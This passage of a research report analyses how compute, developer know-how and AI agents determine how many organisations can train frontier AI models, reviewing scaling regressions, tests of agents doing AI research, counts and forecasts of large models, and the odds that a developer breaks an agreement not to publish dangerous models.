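The first term on the right, $\beta_0$, is a constant. The second is the effect of training compute $c_i$, which they estimated with the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. They found that ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. A model scoring 50% would therefore reach about 69% with ten times the compute and about 83% with a hundred times.

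The term $\delta_t$ measures shared progress, meaning how much better all developers' models became at the same compute, for example because everyone had read the same papers. It takes one value for each of three periods of nine to twelve months. From the first period to the last, this progress had the same effect as using 7.5 times as much compute.

The developer effect, $\nu_j$, is what Mertens and colleagues call "secret sauce". Ten well-known developers each have their own value, and the others fall into three groups by the average size of their models. The value shows how much better a developer's models score than those of small developers after allowing for compute and release date. Dividing it by 0.79 converts it into powers of ten of compute, so an effect of 0.79 is worth ten times the compute:

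$$\text{compute factor} = 10^{\,\nu_j/0.79}.$$

The last term, $\varepsilon_i$, covers everything the other terms leave out, including peculiarities of each model (such as special training for mathematics), luck, and errors in the data.

The developer effects are large. Microsoft's is the largest: a small developer would need about 60.5 times as much compute to get the same score. The compute that gets a small developer's model to 50% would get one of Microsoft's to about 80%. All ten named developers did better than the small ones.

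Models from the same developer also differ widely. After adjusting for compute and release period, a model at the 90th percentile of the ten developers' output used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. On a test of difficult mathematics the ratio was 186, probably because some developers had trained certain models especially for mathematics. A company's average efficiency is therefore a poor guide to how well its next model will perform.

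But at the frontier, compute matters far more than these differences. Mertens and colleagues took the best-scoring models of the first and last periods, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and divided each model's predicted score among the terms of the equation. Compute accounted for 77% of Llama 2's score and 88% of GPT-4.5's, which they summarize as 80–90% of performance at the frontier. The training compute of the top models grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period studied, far more than any plausible gain from technique.

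The 80–90% figure does not apply to models in general. Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models, and 45% among the major developers. Developer effects explained 14% to 34%, depending on which models the calculation included, and a third to a half of the variation remained unexplained.

It is also a share of a score's level, and that share depends on the chosen starting point because a logarithm has no natural zero. Starting from a smaller reference model would attribute more of the score to compute. A more robust version of the result is their calculation that growth in compute alone was enough to produce the whole rise in the top score between the two periods.

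Technique mattered more below the frontier. The least compute a major developer used to reach a fixed, rather low score of 15% fell fiftyfold, from about $10^{23.1}$ to $10^{21.4}$ operations. When small developers are included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. The work of the leaders, and of everyone else who publishes, thus reduces the compute that later developers need to reach any given level of ability. For an agreement not to publish models above a fixed level of danger, this decline matters more than the leaders' advantage at the frontier, if the compute needed for dangerous abilities falls in the same way as the compute needed to answer multiple-choice questions.

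### What the developer effects measure

Developer effect looks odd as a ranking of skill. DeepSeek's factor is 2.3, so by this measure Microsoft used its compute about 26 times as well as DeepSeek did. Yet DeepSeek trained one of the best models in the world during this period, while Microsoft relied on OpenAI for its main products.

The likely reason is that Microsoft's models were mostly small ones from its Phi series, which it trained partly on text generated by larger OpenAI models. The equation counts the compute Microsoft used to train the small models but not the compute OpenAI used to train the larger ones, so it credits some of the benefit of OpenAI's compute to Microsoft's technique. Mertens and colleagues say that developer effects include teacher models and high-quality datasets as well as engineering skill. A newcomer can buy data, and can download a teacher model if someone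 has published one, so a large developer effect needn't mean that the developer knows anything its rivals can't learn.

They also found weak evidence that developers of small models tend to have larger effects, but the estimate was too imprecise to tell whether the pattern was real. If it is, it could be because a developer can experiment with small models and improve its recipe many times for the cost of one frontier run.

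The compute term may instead include some of the effect of know-how. The equation gives each developer a single effect for the whole two and a half years, so it can't represent a team that improves with practice. If a developer's models grew while its staff were learning, some of what the staff learned will look like a benefit of compute. Laboratories also tend to risk their largest runs only on recipes that have worked at smaller sizes. The average result for large runs in the data therefore reflects teams with good reason to expect success, and someone who simply bought the same amount of compute would probably do worse.

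Errors in the compute figures matter too. OpenAI has never published the size of GPT-4.5, and if an outside estimate of its compute were ten times too high, the equation's compute term would be 0.79 log-odds too high. That is slightly more than all the shared progress between the first period and the last.

The data end in March 2025, when the top model was GPT-4.5, a very large model without o1's kind of reasoning training. Developers have since used much more reinforcement learning. The approximation for $c_i$ counts only pre-training tokens, so a gain from reinforcement learning would appear as better technique even if it required a great deal of compute. The data also leave out Meta's Llama 4, the best-known case of a company that had the chips and used them badly. Meta released it in April 2025 and later claimed a tenfold saving from its rebuilt training process.

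Failures are missing for a different reason, and a later cut-off date would not add them. Suppose ten organizations each use $10^{25}$ operations to train a model. Five know what they are doing and score 80%, while the other five end up with models so poor that they never release them. The data would contain only five models, all with the same compute and the same score. A regression on them would suggest that $10^{25}$ operations are enough to score 80%, and know-how would explain none of the variation, even though it had halved the number of capable teams.

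The study is better evidence about what separates the best model from the tenth best. To overtake the leaders, a skilled team needs a similar amount of compute.

### Whether efficiency can make up for a tenfold gap

Epoch AI concludes that a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably couldn't catch up by using it better. This conclusion rests largely on the observation that doubling everyone's training efficiency leaves a tenfold gap unchanged. A developer with little compute can narrow the gap only with methods that help it more than the leaders.

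Laboratories with less compute might catch up by inventing better methods, since a shortage of chips forces them to be economical. DeepSeek found ways to save memory and simplify reinforcement learning, and a laboratory with smaller training runs also loses less when a risky idea fails. But Epoch AI notes that finding and testing new methods takes a lot of compute. Some inventions, including the transformer, also save more compute in larger training runs, so they help the leaders most. OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, and both have more compute than almost anyone else. Epoch AI concludes that the leaders will probably innovate faster than their rivals rather than fall behind.

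A follower that copies a leader doesn't have to find out for itself what works. But leaders can also copy followers, which is easy when the followers publish their weights and methods, and people move in both directions. Epoch AI doubts that even economists who think such spillovers are very important would expect them to make up for having a tenth of the compute.

Training on the output of the leaders' models is the most promising of the three routes because it mainly helps teams that are behind. Small Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output needed several times less pre-training compute to reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science, and orders of magnitude less on a mathematics test. This difference suggests that the small models learned some skills much better than others.

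Savings are smaller in broader comparisons. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens, but its developers had also improved other things, so distillation explains at most part of the saving. People who compared answers from GPT-5 and the much smaller GPT-5-mini preferred the larger model only 56% of the time, though the smaller one does considerably worse on some tests.

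The student model also has to be large enough to learn. On a demanding mathematics competition, R1 solved 79.8% of problems. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters trained on R1's output solved 72.6%, one with 7 billion solved 55.5%, and one with 1.5 billion solved 28.9%. Distillation might therefore make a tenfold gap several times smaller without closing it. However, Epoch AI can't rule out that a breakthrough as large as reasoning models would let a follower catch up entirely.

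The argument is persuasive about drawing level, but a team can stay behind the leaders and still be within half a year of them. How long a lag the compute gap produces depends on how fast everybody is moving. If the leaders have $G$ times as much effective compute (compute multiplied by the efficiency with which a team uses it), and everybody's effective compute grows by a factor of $R$ each year, the follower trails by

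$$L = \frac{\log G}{\log R}$$

years. The shared progress Mertens and colleagues measured, 7.5-fold over about twenty months, comes to roughly 3.4-fold a year. Suppose that compute itself grows fourfold a year, which is close to the growth in Anthropic's spending on it. $R$ is then about 14. A tenfold gap would put the follower ten or eleven months behind. If distillation made the gap three times smaller, the lag would be between five and six months.

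These estimates are rough because spending is an imperfect proxy for operations, and the rate of shared progress comes from a single test and old data. Still, the result is close to the roughly four months by which the best open-weight models trail the frontier. A team can always have less compute than the leaders and never match them, yet still count as frontier-capable by the half-year standard. If everyone's compute stopped growing and only methods improved, the same threefold gap in compute would amount to a lag of about a year.

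All of this assumes that the follower doesn't fall further behind. Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese developers has been fairly stable but might widen over the next two or three years, because American companies are building data centres very quickly while export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy. It also assumes a follower as skilled as DeepSeek or Moonshot. A team that used its compute a third as efficiently would have a gap three times as large, and its lag in the example above would double to nearly eleven months.

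### Whether more researchers can replace missing compute

A laboratory that can't get more chips might hire more people instead. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which is how strongly the mix of two inputs responds to their relative price. Suppose compute becomes 10% cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If laboratories then use about 20% more compute per researcher, $\sigma$ is about 2, and the two inputs are good substitutes. If they use only about 5% more, $\sigma$ is about 0.5, and the laboratories evidently need both.

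The difference matters enormously to someone with a tenth of the leaders' compute. A standard way to write the research a laboratory produces from labour $L$ and compute $K$ is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho},$$

here with equal weight on both inputs for simplicity. Starting from one unit of each, the table shows how many more researchers would make up for losing nine-tenths of the compute.

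| Elasticity of substitution | Researchers needed to produce as much research as before |
|---|---|
| 2.6 | 2.5 times as many |
| 1 | 10 times as many |
| 0.5 | No number is enough: output can't exceed 20% of its old level |
| 0 | No number is enough: output falls to 10% |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each lab chose the mix of researchers and compute that gave it the most for its money, and looked at how the mix changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages. Their two versions of the estimate gave opposite answers.

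The baseline specification counts every unit of research compute equally. The estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is then about 2.6, so the two are good substitutes, and a laboratory with a tenth of the compute could keep up by hiring a few times as many people. The other specification assumes that research progress depends on how many experiments a laboratory can run near the size of the best current models. Those models have grown so fast that a much larger cluster may not allow many more such experiments. On this assumption the elasticity is close to zero, and extra researchers would contribute almost nothing without extra chips.

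Which estimate is closer to the truth depends on how much a team can learn from small experiments. Developers' experience suggests that they can learn a lot, but not everything. Meta forecast the performance of its largest Llama 3 model from much smaller runs, but DeepSeek still had to deal with unstable training in its largest models. The real elasticity may well lie between the two estimates, and may be lower for work on the largest models than for tasks such as cleaning data.

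The data can't settle the question. They cover only four laboratories over ten years, and chips became cheaper relative to wages throughout, so it is hard to separate the effect of price from the effects of anything else that changed steadily. Outsiders also have to estimate much of what private laboratories spend.

Both specifications treat researchers as a quantity of labour, and all four laboratories employed people who already knew how to train strong models. An elasticity of 2.6 would mean that DeepSeek could replace some of its missing chips with more people like those it had, but not that an organization with no experienced staff could do the same by hiring a thousand new graduates. Such an organization might be able to if AI systems could supply the missing experience, because it could then buy part of its know-how as compute.

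## Tests of whether AI agents can supply the missing expertise

A company that has bought a cluster but can't hire experienced engineers might rent AI agents instead. An agent is a language model that can run programs, read the results and keep working for hours without a person directing every step. If agents could do the work of someone who has worked on several large training runs, any company with enough money could buy that know-how, paying by the token.

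### Measurements at Anthropic and OpenAI

The most impressive figures come from the laboratories that sell the agents. They are all self-reported, and outsiders can't check most of them.

Anthropic gives each new model it releases code that trains a small AI system, and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, so the result doesn't mean a real training run would go 52 times faster. The agent could also time every attempt and keep whatever worked, which is much easier than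 deciding what to change in a frontier run.

Another Anthropic experiment, on how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, left more of the work to the agents. Scores ran from 0%, where the strong model did no better than its supervisor, to 100%, where it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. A group of agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models, which is the difficulty Hugging Face described with its own small experiments.

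Anthropic also describes a case closer to the troubleshooting that took up so much of the OPT team's time. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster with very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option responsible. This took about two hours, and Anthropic would normally expect it to take two or three days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, and that attendance has fallen so far that one team stopped holding them. The companies chose these anecdotes, but both involve troubleshooting, a skill that newcomers are likely to lack.

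Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its research and development Claude can do, using an Epoch AI scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of work at this level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic based the figure on internal records such as Slack messages. None of the measured work was fully autonomous, as The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* also notes.

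OpenAI sorted agents' tasks by how long a person would need for them, and over half of the successful tasks in the 4–8 hour range needed at least one human intervention. Agents also did very little high-level planning. The people who intervened worked in OpenAI's research organisation, and many of them presumably knew how to tell whether an experiment was going well. A newcomer that rented the same agents would have to rely on its own staff to notice when an agent was going wrong, so it might fail at many of the tasks that OpenAI counts as successes.

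Anthropic tested this kind of judgement by reviewing 129 moments when one of its researchers had sent a session in an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's actual choice 64% of the time. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Agents may therefore help inexperienced staff more than experts, because inexperienced staff make more bad choices. These staff would still need a way to tell which suggestions to follow.

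It is even less clear how much agents speed up a whole laboratory. Anthropic's engineers merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that the increase in code implies researchers were more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though some of his colleagues disagree. In a March survey of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report that also relied on a staff survey. It criticised the small sample and the wording of the questions, and noted that people find it hard to estimate such effects accurately.

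### Independent tests

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed outside test, which gave agents whole research projects. The projects were the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but hadn't yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The papers' authors could judge the results in detail because they had spent months on the same questions. One question was whether developers can control a language model's personality by adjusting its parameters. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate.

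Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, and separate credits for renting GPUs. It could start other agents, search the web and send drafts to AI reviewers.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing, an agent traced the fault to a missing directory and fixed it. People repaired one bug in the software that ran the agents, but the agents overcame every other technical obstacle. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

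The research was poor. Both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The original authors thought the agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to their own early ones. But the agents tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the first results were disappointing, and never seriously started again. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting errors from the model's internal workings, and when those failed it concluded that no such method would work, which Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called "a huge leap".

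AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same weaknesses, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. That agent found better data but spent its whole budget in just over two days and again produced a weak negative result.

Two projects are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. They published the reviews and as many of the records as they could, so others can check part of their interpretation.

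Catching up with the frontier also differs from writing an original paper. A newcomer could start from DeepSeek's published design, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2. It would then mostly need agents to reproduce known methods and adapt them to its own cluster, which is closer to what they already do well. Anthropic notes that in fifteen months, models went from reproducing about 20% of the results in CORE-Bench, a test based on published papers with their code and data, to reproducing nearly all of them. An agent that knows a method works also has less reason to abandon it after one failed attempt.

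But some of the agents' mistakes would matter just as much to a newcomer. Developers have to choose their data and decide how far to trust small experiments, and the agents did both badly. A team that relied on the agents could reject a good technique after a test too small to detect its benefit, or use a bad technique in a full-size run.

Kirgis and colleagues also list tests in which agents train or fine-tune models directly:

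- In PostTrainBench, agents have a fixed time to improve small language models, which a program then scores on question-answering tests. The people running GPT-5.5 had to tell it to continue each time it stopped early.
- The company Prime Intellect had agents search for faster ways to train a model about as capable as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. It reported that they beat its human baseline.
- The AI Village project asked agents to fine-tune a model in a more open-ended way, and they failed mainly because they chose poor training data.

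Agents evidently do best when a program can score every attempt. These tests all use models far smaller than a frontier model, so they don't show whether an agent could keep a training run going on thousands of GPUs for two months.

### Novices with AI help in a biology laboratory

None of these experiments measured how much an agent helps a person who doesn't know the work. A randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026) did, though in biology. It followed 153 novices in a physical laboratory, some of whom had help from AI models. Only 5.2% of those with AI help completed the core task, compared with 6.6% of those without it, which would be four people and five people if the groups were about the same size.

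With so few successes in either group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, but it does show that the models were far from making most novices competent laboratory workers. The models dated from mid-2025, around when Opus 4 still did worse than a skilled researcher on Anthropic's training-code task. A similar trial in programming might also have been disappointing then, and the laboratory result may not hold for the models of late 2026.

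AI is likely to help more with code than with laboratory work, because a model can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again without human help. In a laboratory, it can only advise someone who has to do the work by hand and describe what happened. A novice may not notice the detail that matters or know how to describe it, much as the laser builders Collins interviewed left things out of their papers. Biological experiments can also take days to fail, while many programs fail in seconds.

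Training a frontier model is only partly like this. Agents can read the loss curve and the records of every GPU, but someone still has to replace broken machines and deal with cabling and cooling. Some errors also take days to appear, as the bug in SmolLM3 did. A newcomer may not keep the comparisons an agent would need to find such errors.

### How agents could change the number of frontier teams

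If anyone can rent capable agents, the number of teams with enough know-how should rise. In the invented example, agents would let all forty organisations with enough compute train a frontier model, so compute would limit the number of teams. Similarly, Anthropic expects that if AI systems ever build their successors alone, the pace of progress will depend on compute and on how quickly the systems find more efficient methods.

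Renting agents seems affordable for anyone who can pay for a frontier training run. By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of agent time a day, at the prices customers pay. At $600 each per day, 150 people working 250 days a year would spend $22.5 million. Even at $7,000 a day, which the heaviest-using tenth of OpenAI's researchers exceed, they would spend about $260 million. By comparison, DeepSeek raised about $7.4 billion in its first outside funding round.

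The experiments that agents run cost extra. Agents are in effect additional researchers, so Whitfill and Wu's conflicting estimates leave it unclear whether agents could make up for a shortage of chips or would mostly be waiting for chips. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as agents remove other obstacles.

The leading laboratories could also keep the best agents for themselves. Anthropic moved in this direction with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. According to the company's technical documentation, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic limited the model's effectiveness on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as building pretraining pipelines or distributed training systems. Anthropic said it didn't want to speed up other developers whose safeguards might be weaker. Lambert suspected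 that it also wanted to protect its lead.

At first Anthropic didn't tell users when the limits applied. After an outcry it apologised and kept the limits but made them visible. Willison quotes its announcement that Fable 5 would now pass flagged requests to Opus 4.8. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but that traffic may include requests from many of the people trying to build a competing model.

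These limits probably don't deprive newcomers of much engineering help. Opus 4.8 did all the engineering for Kirgis and colleagues. Newcomers can also download Moonshot's Kimi K3, which matches Opus 4.8 on at least one index and which no American laboratory can withdraw. They would lose more if a developer kept private a future model that had the judgement Opus 4.8 lacked. Open-weight models are about four months behind, so newcomers might not wait long for an equivalent, but the leaders would be using the private model in the meantime.

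Leading labs already get a head start because they can use a model before they release it. Lambert estimates that Anthropic finished training Fable 5 more than two months before the public could use it. Leading labs can also run far more agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, several for every employee.

The formula for a follower's lag gives a rough idea of how much access to agents could matter. Suppose the leaders have 3.3 times as much effective compute as a follower. Everyone's compute grows fourfold a year, and better methods multiply effective compute by another 3.4. Suppose also that agents double the speed at which methods improve, so the factor for anyone using them becomes $3.4^2 \approx 11.6$. The table shows the follower's lag after one year, meaning how long ago the leaders had the same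 effective compute.

| Who uses the agents | Follower's lag after one year |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 5.5 months |
| Everybody | 3.7 months |
| Only the leaders | 7.6 months |

The follower stays well within half a year of the leaders if everybody uses the agents. If only the leaders use them, the follower falls more than half a year behind, and its lag keeps growing in later years. The doubling is an invented figure, and it may be too high if a shortage of compute is already delaying experiments.

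Both predictions could also come true. Agents could let many more organisations train a model as good as today's best, while the leaders use better agents to move further ahead. Fewer teams would then be close to the frontier, but more could release a model above some fixed level of danger.

### Observations that would favour one prediction

The clearest evidence that agents can supply the missing expertise would be a company with plenty of chips but no experienced staff using agents to get within half a year of the leaders. The company would have to disclose who corrected the agents and how often, since a few experienced advisers could account for the result. If a newcomer got that close by hiring a dozen people from OpenAI, it would show only that a company can catch up by hiring experienced people, which Meta has already shown.

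Researchers could test this without waiting for such a company. They could give a cluster and a published recipe to teams of competent programmers who have never run a large training job, and randomly choose which teams may use agents. They could then plant a bug that leaves the loss looking normal, like the one in SmolLM3, and record how much compute each team wastes before finding it. Comparing these teams with veterans working without agents would show how much of the gap the agents had closed. The test would need enough GPUs for machines to fail regularly, or it would miss much of what makes large runs hard.

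OpenAI and Anthropic could get some evidence from data they already have by comparing how often new employees and veterans succeed with agents on equally difficult tasks. If new employees succeed as often, the agents are probably supplying much of the missing skill. If veterans do much better, the agents are mainly multiplying skill that people already have. Even equal success rates wouldn't guarantee that an isolated team could succeed, because new employees can ask their colleagues for help.

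The gap between open and closed models is another test. If agents mainly help newcomers, more developers should get within half a year of the frontier, including some without staff from the established laboratories. The gap should widen if agents mainly help the leaders, even as the followers' models improve quickly. Export controls or the leaders' larger data centres could also widen the gap, so it would be stronger evidence if it widened among teams whose share of the world's compute hadn't changed.

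Pay is harder to interpret. Laboratories might stop offering very high pay to experienced training engineers if agents could replace them, but they might offer even more if one good engineer could direct a hundred agents. If well-funded newcomers stopped trying to hire veterans and still trained strong models, that would be stronger evidence that agents can supply the expertise.

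## Counts and forecasts of how many developers could release a frontier model

Nobody seems to have directly counted the developers that could break an agreement not to publish dangerous models. Instead, researchers have mostly counted the models trained with more than a certain amount of compute.

### Counts of models and developers

Epoch AI keeps a list of models that took at least $10^{25}$ operations to train, about half as many as GPT-4 took. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold to identify models that may pose systemic risks. By mid-2025 the list had 33 models, and Epoch AI couldn't rule out that another 22 met the threshold.

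The 33 models came from 12 developers. OpenAI had eight, Google six and Anthropic five, so three companies accounted for more than half. Meta, Mistral, xAI, Zhipu and the start-up Inflection had two each. Nvidia, ByteDance, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco had one each. At least four developers (Meta, Nvidia, Mistral and xAI) have published the weights of a model on the list.

Passing the threshold shows that a developer had enough compute, but not that it used it well. The list includes Aramco, whose model attracted little attention, but not DeepSeek, because R1 used too little compute. It also includes Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training at the time with about 13 times as much compute as R1. Meta later reportedly discussed abandoning it, according to Epoch AI. Inflection's two models count even though Microsoft hired most of the company's staff in March 2024.

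Many developers don't publish how much compute they use, so Epoch AI estimated some of the figures from test scores. For models whose compute was known, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B used $7.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, but Epoch's estimate was $1.5 \times 10^{25}$, which would have put the model on the list. The method overestimates the compute used by skilled teams because their models score higher than others trained with the same compute.

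Other counts give very different numbers. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) found that more than 150 organisations, over ten times the number of developers on Epoch AI's list, had published a foundation model of any size by 2024. Of these, 95 had first done so in 2023. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a plan for managing the risks of frontier models in 2025. A company can write such a plan without being able to train a frontier model, and a capable developer that hasn't written one may be more likely to hold out.

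Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI as the developers that probably had the most compute in 2025–26. A count of chip owners would give yet another result, because OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute and Google DeepMind can't use many of the chips that Google owns.

These five and the seven or more Chinese developers counted in *Red Lines* make at least twelve. Some of those Chinese developers may be more than half a year behind, but the total leaves out Mistral, Amazon, Nvidia and Thinking Machines. A dozen or so is therefore a reasonable guess at how many developers are now within about a year of the leaders.

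New York may soon have an official count of the large frontier developers operating in the state. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that they have to register by 1 January 2027. These are developers that use more than $10^{26}$ operations to train a model, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the state opened its registration portal on 10 November.

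The register will omit some developers that matter for an agreement on open weights. A start-up that gives its models away and has few paying customers could easily have revenue below $500 million, and a foreign developer might have no connection to New York. A team as efficient as DeepSeek was in 2025 could also stay below the compute threshold.

### Forecasts of how many models there will be

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the number of models above various compute thresholds to the end of 2028. They expected the total compute used for AI worldwide to grow about fourfold a year. They assumed that 30–40% of it would go to training released models, and divided this between large and small models in the proportions observed from 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) made a similar forecast to 2030, but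 started from how much developers will invest in the largest training run.

| Forecast | What it counts | Middle estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | Models above $10^{25}$ operations by the end of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Kumar and Manning | Models above $10^{26}$ operations by the end of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Kumar and Manning | New models in 2028 with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute | 15 | 7–35 |
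| Epoch AI | Models above $10^{26}$ operations by 2030 | 235 | 61–528 |
| Epoch AI | New models in 2030 with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute | 11 | 3–56 |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% intervals, while Epoch AI's come from a conservative and an aggressive scenario. In both forecasts, the number of models above a fixed threshold grows very quickly. But in Kumar and Manning's forecast, the number near the largest training run hardly changes, with a middle estimate of 14–16 a year from 2025 to 2028.

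Kumar and Manning tested their method by estimating the counts for 2020–2023, and every actual count fell within their intervals. But they had fitted the method to data from 2017–2023, so this isn't an independent test.

Neither forecast gives a number of developers. Epoch AI's list had 2.75 models per developer, and at that ratio 81 models would come from about 29 developers. This is probably too many, because established companies keep adding models. If each developer near the frontier releases two or three large models a year, the 15 new models that Kumar and Manning forecast for 2028 would come from five to eight developers.

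The forecasts also depend on assumptions about how many developers will compete. Kumar and Manning had to choose what share of all training compute goes to the largest run. If the share is half, at most two developers can train a model that large, and if it is 5%, at most twenty can. They gave more weight to small shares because they expected more companies to join. In Epoch AI's conservative scenario, only one or two developers keep investing in larger runs.

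Neither forecast includes know-how, but extrapolating from past models assumes that a lack of it will keep out about as many organisations as before. If AI agents or hiring made know-how much easier to get, the number of models could rise faster than in either forecast.

The number of chips in the world sets an upper limit on how many developers could train a frontier model at once. An Nvidia H100 running at 40% of its peak speed does about $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, so a run of $10^{27}$ operations in 90 days needs about 320,000 H100s. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the world's AI compute at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s. That is enough for about 60 such runs at once if the chips are used for nothing else. If only a tenth of the chips were available for final runs, there would be enough for about six.

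### A fixed level of capability and a moving frontier

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why the two kinds of count behave so differently. In their model, the performance $p$ that a developer can get from an investment of $i$ dollars is

$$p = f_a\left(f_h(i)\right).$$

Here $f_h$ is the number of operations the money buys, and $f_a$ is the performance a developer can get from those operations. Both improve over time as chips become cheaper and training methods become more efficient.

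Each year, the improvement lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same investment also buys better performance each year, which they call the performance effect. The largest investors benefit from this too, so they stay ahead and usually discover new capabilities first.

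An invented example shows how far apart the two pools can get. Suppose 10 organisations can afford a $1 billion training run, 20 can afford a $500 million run, 100 can afford a $100 million run, and so on. Suppose also that training efficiency triples every year, the leaders spend 2.4 times as much on each year's best model as on the previous year's, and nobody else's budget changes.

| | Now | In one year | In two years |
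|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of training a model as good as today's best | $1 billion | $333 million | $111 million |
| Organisations that can afford it | 10 | 30 | 90 |
| Cost of training the best model at the time | $1 billion | $2.4 billion | $5.8 billion |
| Organisations that can afford it | 10 | 4 | 2 |

If every organisation's budget also grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, the number that could afford the best model would stay at 10, but in two years more than 500 could afford to match today's best model.

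The growth rate of 2.4 is Epoch AI's estimate of how fast the cost of frontier training runs has risen since 2016, as cited in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Since 2020 the rate has been 3.5. *Sovereign by necessity?* concludes that a determined state "can always build last year's model". Developers' budgets are unlikely to grow equally, because customers now pay for much of the leaders' compute. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

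Pilz and colleagues mostly assume that everyone benefits equally from better methods. They acknowledge that compute alone doesn't guarantee a powerful model, because large training runs also need talented researchers. In the example, if only a quarter of the 90 organisations had the know-how, 22 or 23 could match today's best model two years from now. But that share should also rise as developers publish their recipes and agents improve.

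The wording of an agreement therefore determines which developers it would cover. A rule against publishing models within half a year of the frontier would apply to a small and perhaps stable group, while a rule against publishing any model that can, for instance, help someone make a biological weapon would apply to a group that grows every year. Their lead would still give the leading developers time to prepare. Pilz and colleagues suggest that these developers could use their better models to find security flaws before weaker models can exploit them, but doubt that this would work as well in biology.

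### Estimating the chance of a release

The number of capable developers isn't enough to forecast releases of dangerous models, because most of those developers might keep to an agreement not to release them. Let $C$ be the number of organisations with enough compute and $s$ the share of them that have the know-how, so the number of capable developers is $n = C \times s$. Let $h$ be the chance that a capable developer releases a dangerous model despite the agreement.

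Each developer keeps to the agreement with probability $1 - h$. If they all decide independently, the chance that every one of them keeps to it is $(1-h)^n$, so the chance of at least one release is

$$P = 1 - (1 - h)^n.$$

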